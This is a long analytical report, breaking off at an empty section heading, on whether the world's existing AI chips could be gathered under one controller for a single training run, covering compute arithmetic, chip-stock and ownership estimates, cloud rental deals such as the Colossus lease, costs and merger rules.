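# Consolidating the World's Existing AI Compute into One Training Run

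## The question and the concepts it needs

Consolidating AI compute means putting AI chips that already run in data centers under one controller and using them together to train a single model. "Compute" is the field's word for the arithmetic that such chips perform. A developer who wants more compute normally orders new chips and waits for them and for the buildings and power they need. A government or firm in a hurry might instead seek existing chips, including those that run chatbots, those that cloud companies rent out, and those in rival laboratories' clusters. The question is whether anyone could gather enough of these chips quickly enough for the result to matter.

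The idea is attractive because even the largest training runs use a small share of the world's AI chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had about 5% of the world's AI compute in use at the end of 2024, that around 40% of this went to training runs, and that about 60% of the training compute went to attempts at a next-generation base model. Those attempts therefore used about 1.2% of the world's AI compute. Most of OpenAI's other chips served customers or generated synthetic training data. Dean calls this split inside OpenAI a best guess, and supposed that some 70% of the chips at Google and Meta did other work, largely recommendation systems. A similar proportion follows from *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a late 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware. It estimated that a cluster roughly equal to all the AI chips then in use could,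 in 100 days, complete a run 100 times the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest known at the time.

### Gathering chips and buying chips

The size of the largest run equals the world's stock of chips, multiplied by the share that one developer controls, multiplied by the fraction of that share used for one run. Buying new chips mainly increases the stock, and it is very expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion for 2026. Consolidation increases the other two factors without changing the stock.

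Consolidation therefore gives a one-time, limited gain. On Dean's figures for 2024, a developer who devoted every AI chip in the world to its largest pretraining run could make that run about 80 times bigger, but would then have to wait for new chips to grow it further. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate a multiple of only four to five for an American national project, assuming that the project keeps giving the same fraction of its chips to its largest run. Getting much more than that requires interrupting the chips' current work, and this disruption, rather than the expense, is the main drawback of consolidation.

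### What a training run is

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the longest phase in the classic recipe, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text. After each batch of text, the training software computes the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to improve the predictions, and then makes those adjustments. Processing one batch and updating the parameters is called a step.

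Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks (these attempts are called rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Inference means using a model to produce output, for customers or for rollouts, without changing its parameters. Each user's question can be answered independently, so an inference fleet can consist of many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with one another.

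Chips in a pretraining run cannot work independently in this way, for two reasons. First, the model is too large for one chip. This report's worked example has 72 trillion parameters, which fill 144 terabytes at two bytes each. One Nvidia B200, a leading chip of 2025, has 192 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone would take about 750 of these chips working together. Second, a single B200 working at a normal pace would need about a million years to finish the run, so millions of chips must work on it at once. Because they are all improving the same parameters, they must keep combining their results.

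Engineers divide a run among chips in four ways, and large runs usually mix them:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, after which the groups add up their gradients.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic inside a single layer of the model.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers and pass intermediate results down the line.
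- In expert parallelism, different chips hold different specialized sub-networks ("experts"), and each token travels to the few experts that the model selects for it.

Data parallelism combines the chips' partial results through an all-reduce, an operation that adds them up and gives every chip the total. Training is synchronous if every copy of the model is brought into agreement this way at every step, which means that all participants must wait for the slowest one. How long the exchange takes depends on the links' bandwidth (how much data they carry per second) and latency (how long the first bit takes to arrive). An operator can buy more bandwidth, but distance sets a minimum latency because signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

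### Two formulas and the reference run

Engineers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts, and the speed of chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Two formulas carry most of the reckoning. The first gives what a model needs:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximate. For each token, each active parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and computing the gradient takes about four more. The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token.

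The second formula gives what a set of chips can deliver:

run compute = chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into training the model. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI reports values between 17% and 55% for notable models, including an estimated 34% for GPT-4.

The reference run comes from the same analysis:

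| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Total compute | about 5×10^28 FLOP |
| Duration | 100 days, or 8.64×10^6 seconds |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion active per token |
| Training text | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Hardware | about 51,000 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks with 72 GPUs each, 3.7 million GPUs in all |
| Peak rate | about 2×10^22 FLOP/s together, 5×10^15 per GPU |
| Utilization | 30% |
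| Power | about 10 gigawatts |

The reference run needs 6 × (4×10^12) × (2×10^15) = 4.8×10^28 FLOP. The available compute is (3.7×10^6) × (5×10^15) × 0.30 × (8.64×10^6), which is also 4.8×10^28 FLOP. For scale, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters and was trained on a little over 30 trillion tokens. The first formula gives about 5×10^25 FLOP for it, a thousandth of the reference run.

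The supply formula counts every second of the 100 days as training time, but real clusters lose some of that time to failures and restarts. Goodput is the share of machine time spent on useful training steps. At 90% goodput, a 100-day run takes about 111 days.

Epoch AI's example assumes a new cluster of identical racks at 23 sites, whereas a consolidator has to use whatever chips the present owners have. The run is also pure pretraining, which Epoch AI chose as the hardest case for scattered machines. A real project of this size would probably spend much of its compute on synthetic data and rollouts, which are easier to spread across sites. The model is trained on 500 tokens per active parameter, while the usual rule of thumb for the best use of training compute is 20. Developers often overtrain like this because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

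### Which arithmetic the peak rate refers to

A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits it uses for each number, and halving the bits roughly doubles the rate. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The reference run's 2×10^22 FLOP/s is for 8-bit numbers and excludes sparsity, a hardware shortcut for skipping zeros that inflates the rates in some sales material. If the run used 16-bit numbers, the same racks would need about 200 days.

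Mixing 16-bit and 8-bit figures can easily throw an estimate off by a factor of two. Berg and Ho explicitly include the doubling in their calculation. Without it, their estimate of 1.2×10^29 FLOP for a national project would be 6×10^28. Dean gives the same future training run as 2×10^28 FLOP in 16-bit terms and 4×10^28 in 8-bit terms. Epoch AI's comparison with the world's chips also depends on the number format. In the notes, the stock in late 2025 is about 10^22 FLOP/s, half the rate of the imagined cluster, but that figure seems to be based on 16-bit rates. Doubling it closes the gap, though not completely, because some older chips have no fast 8-bit mode for training.

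Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak rate. At 30% utilization, the reference run needs just under 10 million H100e for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 19 million in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Where the question comes from

The idea entered public debate mainly through arguments about a government AI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort by 2027 or 2028. He wanted that effort to "use every GPU we can find", but put more emphasis on a new trillion-dollar cluster. As of December 2026, the laboratories remain separate companies.

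In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, treated consolidating private compute as one of three defining features of such a project. However, most of the growth in their estimate comes from buying chips, and they acknowledge that they do not address the difficulties of obtaining the compute.

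AI 2027, a forecast in story form from April 2025, describes a merger most explicitly. It has two endings, called "race" and "slowdown". Before the story splits, White House officials draw up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over industry, to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to the leading company. The merger happens only in the slowdown ending, where the President, with the cooperation of the rival firms' leaders, shuts down five companies' AGI projects and sells most of their compute to the leader. The leader's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. In the story, China begins pooling its companies' compute in mid-2026.

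A footnote to the slowdown ending puts the American share of world compute at 70%. The merger leaves out 20 percentage points of that, because those chips are in small clusters, do critical work, or are otherwise too hard to gather and secure. Both figures are assumptions with no calculation behind them. The merged chips' workload is also less demanding in the story than in the reference run, since the leading company has already switched from giant new pretraining runs to continuous reinforcement learning.

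Others have asked whether pooling is a good idea. The main text is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), which leaves open whether the speedup from "compute amalgamation" would outweigh whatever else slows a single project down. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas are obvious candidates. Forethought found the overall balance very unclear and tentatively judged centralization bad because it concentrates power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the same trade-offs for a project among several countries.

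### What a consolidation has to get through

Whether pooling compute is wise is a separate question from whether it is possible. A plan to train one model on existing chips has to get through all of the following, roughly in this order, and a good result on one does little to make up for a bad result on another.

1. Enough chips must exist, in working order, in the hands of owners whom the consolidator can identify.
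2. The consolidator must get control of them within weeks or months, by reassigning its own machines, by renting or buying other people's, or by legal compulsion. Chips abroad bring in other governments.
3. One run must be able to use that many chips. Beyond some number of tokens per step, further tokens teach the model little, and a run with a deadline can only make its steps so short.
4. The links between the chips must carry the traffic. One very large site is the simplest arrangement. Several distant sites need either very fast connections or a training method that synchronizes less often.
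5. Chips with poor connections, such as many inference fleets, must have something useful to do, for instance producing rollouts.
6. Different chip generations and makers, with different software, must be able to work on the same model.
7. The data, the code and the staff must be ready when the chips are, and the run must survive the constant hardware failures that come with millions of parts.
8. The finished model must be worth more than the work that stopped to make room for it.

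## Counting the chips and finding who controls them

No one keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate the number from what chip makers earn. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most complete public estimate, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei since 2022. These companies supply the large majority of the world's AI compute.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold from the company's reported quarterly revenue for AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated average price. For example, Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. If about 80% of that came from Hopper chips (the H100 and its close relative the H200) at around $28,000 each, Nvidia sold roughly 2.9 million of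 them. Epoch AI's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs outside China. These figures are a useful check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

The other makers disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI divides Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI bases its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, in which it has the least confidence, on a company disclosure and evidence about large sites. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

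Epoch AI then converts each chip model to H100e by its peak 8-bit rate, counting either floating-point or integer operations. This overstates the training capacity of some older chips. An Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e because of its integer rate, but developers normally train on it in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half that speed.

Some of the chips sold are not running, either because they have worn out or because their owners have not yet installed them. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but the error is probably small because sales have grown so fast. By its quarterly figures, the roughly 900,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 are equivalent to less than 300,000 H100e. Installation delays matter more. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the final owner then has to set up the machines. CoreWeave,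 a company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

### The total at the end of 2025 and now

Cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were operating if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two. The reference run would have used just under 10 million H100e, roughly 60% to 80% of the world's operating stock.

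The stock has grown a lot since then. Total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, an average that includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI found that additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at a factor of 2.6.

Multiplying the end-2025 figures by 2.6 gives about 52 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, and 42 million or 31 million operating, depending on the lag. Adding up quarterly sales gives nearly the same total. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments that add up to 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 2026 adds about 33 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations rely largely on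 Epoch AI's data.

TPU shipments offer a rough check on the trend. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If TPUs made up the same 22% of shipments as in late 2025, the industry shipped about 9 million H100e that quarter, which is what the trend predicts. But TPU shipments had doubled since the previous quarter, so the same calculation gives only half as much for the second quarter.

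A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore 40 million H100e in operation, give or take 10 million. In April 2025, Dean forecast 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027, and the forecast has held up well. The reference run now needs about a quarter of the operating stock. At the current growth rate, the stock grows by about 30% during a 100-day run, so a consolidator who counts chips only at the start will miss the many added during the run.

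### Makers and generations

Nvidia supplied about 65% of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025, Google 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Nvidia's share of all compute sold so far is also above 60%. A consolidator who uses only one maker's chips therefore gives up more than a third of the world's compute.

Most of the Nvidia compute in service is Blackwell. In October 2025, the 3 million Blackwell GPUs Huang reported, at about 2.5 H100e each, already had almost twice the compute of the 4 million Hoppers. On the projection above, chips sold during 2026 make up about 60% of all AI compute ever sold, and those from before 2025 only about 13%. Few chips from Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, can be running yet, because Nvidia had recognized no revenue from it through July 2026 and installation takes time.

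### Owners, tenants and operators

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies often called hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for the other three together. These figures are for chips sold, so the operating fleets were somewhat smaller.

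The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
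| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power to chips at about 945 H100e per megawatt for a comparable mix of Nvidia chips, which gives 1.8 million H100e. The full model's median is slightly lower. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud computing spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million. The Google and Meta figures are much less certain because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

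The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operating stock with a one-quarter lag and about half with a two-quarter lag. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half. Merging all the leading laboratories would therefore leave at least as much compute outside the merged organization as inside it, unless the owners also ended other customers' contracts.

For a consolidator, the most important person is whoever can stop the job on a chip and start another. That may be neither the owner nor the company whose model is running. Microsoft, for instance, rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers. It also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using chips that may equal up to 25% of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably cannot reassign those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors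 own part of some data centers through joint ventures, and that others serve as collateral for loans. Changing how these data centers are used could then require consent from an investor or lender as well as a tenant.

### Where the chips are

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records and Chinese production. Epoch AI's ownership data puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. *Geopolitics of AI*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute there. Adding the median to the ownership figure raises China's share to between 8% and 9%, roughly in line with the 10% estimate.

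Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and neither the ownership figure nor Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes those chips. Domestic production is unlikely to change China's share soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Some American-owned chips are outside the United States because the hyperscalers build data centers abroad, and American companies also rent capacity from foreign ones. At the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, the Emirati company G42 is the owner and OpenAI is the user. The five hyperscalers and SpaceX together owned about 74% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, and smaller American cloud companies owned an unknown part of the rest. An estimate of 75% for all American-controlled chips is therefore on the cautious side, and 85% is possible.

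### What the chips are doing

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Research had a larger share in 2024, when most of its compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If all five developers had split their compute as OpenAI did, about 3 million H100e would have gone to research and training of every kind, or 15% to 25% of the world's operating stock.

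The hyperscalers mostly use their chips to serve cloud customers, support their own AI laboratories, or run AI inside their products. Epoch AI does not know which use is largest. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of its own Gemini models. The other half supports Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommender systems, which choose the content and advertisements each person sees. Outside analysts estimated that Meta split its compute roughly evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025, before the company moved more of its effort to frontier AI.

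The remaining users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly available models, and groups working on images, sound, biology or robotics. Taking over their chips would interrupt many unrelated services. Recommender systems would be especially expensive to stop, because Google and Meta credit AI for recent growth in their advertising revenue.

### The largest sites and the chips nobody tracks

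These chips are spread over many sites. The largest data center at the end of 2025 was the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 470,000 H100e, or 3% of the operating stock. The largest now is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI expected to reach about 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. That is also about 3% of the stock, because the world total has grown at a similar rate.

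Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were each due to reach about a million H100e by November. Based on the capacity Epoch AI expected by early December, a consolidator would need the 21 largest sites in Epoch's database to reach 10 million H100e. At least two of those sites are outside the United States.

Public information about chips beyond those sites is limited. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted about 461,000 Hopper GPUs in service in publicly known Nvidia clusters as of July 2026, while Nvidia had sold 4 million by October 2025. It also counted about 100,000 GPUs in Grace-Blackwell systems, the most common form of Blackwell. Epoch AI's site database also covers only a minority of the world's stock. A consolidator would need owners' or sellers' records to find most of the chips, and would have to ask operators which ones are available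 for new work.

### Four tiers

The compute a consolidator could put into a training run depends mainly on how many of these owners and users take part. The table gives central estimates and plausible ranges for four cases. Run compute is calculated for 100 days at 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming that every chip in the tier works on the run and no time is lost to failures.

| Tier | Operating H100e, end of 2025 | Operating H100e, December 2026 | Power of the computing equipment, December 2026 | Run compute in 100 days, December 2026 |
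|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's fleet (OpenAI) | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2) | 6 million (4–9) | 6 GW (4–9) | 3×10^28 FLOP (2–5×10^28) |
| One hyperscaler's fleet (Google) | 4 million (3–5) | 10 million (7–13) | 10 GW (7–13) | 5×10^28 FLOP (4–7×10^28) |
| All US-controlled chips | 12 million (8–17) | 30 million (21–43) | 30 GW (21–43) | 1.5×10^29 FLOP (1.1–2.2×10^29) |
| The world | 16 million (12–20) | 40 million (30–50) | 40 GW (30–50) | 2×10^29 FLOP (1.5–2.6×10^29) |

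The December 2026 counts are projections. The OpenAI count relies on Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI's compute would grow about fourfold again in 2026, and on outside forecasts that the company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year. Anthropic's fleet may be about as large, since its capacity in the same forecasts is similar. The Google row assumes that the company has kept its quarter of the world's stock, and includes the chips it rents to others.

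The power column uses one gigawatt per million H100e. Epoch AI's conversion gives slightly more for the Nvidia mix of late 2025 and about 0.8 gigawatts for Blackwell alone. Cooling and electrical losses add 10% to 70%, depending on the building. Dean expected 0.7 gigawatts per million H100e in 2026 for the whole data center, which now looks too low. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a world total of tens of gigawatts in July 2026, which is consistent with the table but too imprecise to confirm the one-gigawatt figure.

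On these figures, Google's fleet alone could supply the reference run if the company stopped everything else, and OpenAI's could do so in about five months.

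## Getting the machines by reallocation, rental or purchase

A firm has four voluntary ways to put existing chips into a training run. It can reassign machines it already controls, rent spare capacity from a cloud company, take over another firm's contract or site, or buy the company that owns the chips. Reassigning machines takes hours or days, and buying a company can take more than a year.

### Reassigning a firm's own machines

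Cloud customers normally buy machine time and choose what to run on it, so a developer can reassign rented chips almost as freely as its own. Moving a server from inference to training means stopping one program, loading another and connecting the server to the training data, which takes hours if the software is ready. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has a system that distributes its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes years of investment in that system. A firm without a similar system would probably take longer to start.

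A developer such as OpenAI could most easily reassign the half or so of its chips that it uses for research and training, because customers wouldn't be affected. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026. Published figures for its total compute spending in that period range from about $8.6 billion to $12.1 billion, so serving customers accounted for between 20% and 28% of the total. Anthropic could redirect most of its compute without turning away paying customers, but it would have to stop the experiments behind its next models.

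Switching off inference would free fewer chips at a much higher cost. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the revised prospectus, reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, a 100-day shutdown would cost about $18 billion in sales. Anthropic would do better to rent other chips, even at several times the price it usually pays, if it could find them.

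The damage would also outlast the shutdown. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Other customers have committed to minimum spending over several years. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, and refusing to deliver it could breach those contracts. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers, since much of what it has promised them does not depend on usage.

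A firm could instead divert only the chips that customers do not need at a given hour. Demand for Claude seems to peak when Europeans and Americans are both at work. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, reports that Anthropic made usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more heavily against subscribers' limits, to push work into quieter hours. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its inference service occupied 278 servers at the busiest point of one day and 227 on average, and that it moved spare servers to research and training at night. On those figures, a fleet sized for peak demand has about 18% of its servers free on average over the day.

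Demand probably varies less over the day for a service with customers on every continent, so a reasonable estimate is that 10% to 20% of inference chips are free when demand is low. For a firm that devotes half its compute to inference, this is 5% to 10% of the total. These chips are available for only part of each day, so they are better suited to producing rollouts than to pretraining.

Over a few months, a firm could go further by suspending free services, delaying work that is not urgent and serving smaller models. If this freed 20% to 40% of its inference chips, a firm that splits its fleet evenly between research and inference could put 60% to 70% of the fleet into one run, including all its research chips. These percentages are guesses, since no large developer is known to have tried this. OpenAI, with an estimated 6 million H100e, would then finish the reference run in 220 to 260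 days.

### What cloud contracts allow

Cloud companies sell capacity on several terms. Spot capacity is cheap because the provider can take it back almost immediately (Amazon gives two minutes' warning). On-demand customers keep their machines for as long as they pay, but have no guarantee of getting more. Reserved capacity, the usual arrangement for large AI clusters, typically commits both sides for a year or more.

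A cloud company that wants chips for its own run can evict spot customers within minutes. To take back reserved machines, it has to wait for the reservations to end, buy the customers out or break its contracts. Service guarantees usually compensate customers for outages with credit toward later bills, but a provider that deliberately evicted a customer would probably face a claim for much more. Customers still worry about losing access. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own compute needs first.

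An outside firm would find it harder to get machines because long contracts already cover much of the world's cloud capacity. Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories may buy out some current users. A firm could also seek capacity that is under contracts with short notice periods. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years and either party can end them on 90 days' notice. A third firm could therefore pay SpaceX to give notice and then take over the chips without anyone breaking a contract.

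### The Colossus rental

The best real example of a quick transfer is Anthropic's rental of a data center from a direct competitor. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, including its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (about 300,000 H100e). On May 3 Anthropic signed a deal to rent the whole site, which it announced on May 6. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the machines would come online within the month.

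The deal soon grew to include part of the newer Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that capacity would ramp up during May and June at a reduced fee. The transfer was therefore due to take about eight weeks, from signing until the full monthly fee began.

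This transfer was easier than most for two reasons. SpaceX was already moving its training to Colossus 2, so it had little work to displace. Anthropic wanted the chips mainly for inference, as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported, rather than for one large training run.

SpaceX had struggled to train on the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that engineers ran into latency problems when they tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away. Aging network equipment and a mix of chip generations added to the trouble. Although the rental is good evidence that a firm can get control of 300,000 H100e within weeks, it does little to show that those chips could then join a giant training run.

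The contract's exit terms matter to anyone else who wants the machines. In the June version, either party could end the contract by giving 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the minimum term was about 180 days. Cape Fear Advisors also report that SpaceX told regulators it could easily find other customers for the chips, given the shortage.

By October the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other. A rival that wanted these chips now would have to wait until April or May 2027, unless Anthropic agreed to leave sooner.

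If the 105,000 GPUs added after the first announcement are all Blackwells, the June deal covered about 560,000 H100e at around $3 per H100e-hour. At that price, $3.1 billion a month pays for about 1.4 million H100e. On this rough estimate, one of the richest buyers in the industry would have needed seven months to get 15% of the reference run's chips from this supplier.

Google followed in June with a similar deal to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Neither side can use the 90-day exit before the end of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Google has the largest fleet of all, so its choice to rent more suggests that ready capacity was scarce. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, will also pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*.

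Such rentals can also leave the owner with fewer chips for its own models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from these two tenants, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

### The rental bill

The cost of renting chips for a run is simple to calculate if the price stays the same:

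rental bill = H100e × hours × price per H100e-hour

Renting 5 million H100e for 100 days (2,400 hours) at $2.50 per H100e-hour costs $30 billion. This covers a little over half of the reference run's 9.3 million H100e. Prices in October 2026 were somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for actual transactions at smaller cloud companies and a median advertised rate of $3.53, based on only 36 listings.

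| Price per H100e-hour | 5 million H100e, 100 days | Whole reference run |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (round figure) | $30 billion | $56 billion |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $33 billion | $61 billion |
| About $3.05 (estimate for the June Colossus deal) | $37 billion | $68 billion |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $42 billion | $78 billion |

Few owners would rent out a fleet this large for only 100 days. Renting 5 million H100e at $2.74 an hour each for 180 days, the minimum term in the first Colossus deal, would cost $59 billion. Short terms also raise the hourly price. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and said, in a statement quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that it cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. Largely as a result, Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

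A buyer of this size would also raise prices. The number of installed chips can hardly change within weeks, so the buyer would have to outbid people who are already using them. GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Their combined fleets at the end of 2025 were far smaller than this order.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that a third of the operating stock, about 13 million H100e, is open to bids, and that each 1% rise in price cuts other users' demand by about 1%. For the newcomer to get 5 million, the other users must cut their use by 38%, which requires a price 60% higher. That raises the bill from $33 billion to $53 billion. The increase is larger if other users are less willing to give up their chips.

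The market has loosened since October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. This helps a renter, but an order of 5 million H100e is more than half of what the industry probably shipped in the third quarter, so unsold servers are unlikely to cover much of it.

Several firms could pay these sums. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, though it had also committed to spend several times that amount on future compute. Finding enough owners willing to release their chips at the same time looks harder than raising the money.

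### Buying the owner

A company's buyer acquires its obligations along with its chips. Customers normally keep their contracts when a cloud company is sold, and lenders keep their claims on chips that serve as collateral. Buying a cloud company whose machines are rented out for the next three years therefore frees few chips immediately. A developer that runs its own models on its own chips is a better target because the buyer can stop that work.

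Some sellers may soon accept low prices. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted that many of the more than 200 smaller cloud firms would fail. He runs a competitor of those firms, so his forecast deserves some caution.

Large mergers also take time to clear. American law requires the parties to notify the government and usually to wait 30 days. A full investigation can take about a year. The buyer may not take control of the target's operations in the meantime. It can sign an ordinary rental contract, but regulators could treat a lease of the entire fleet as an early start to the merger.

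### Whether rivals may pool their machines

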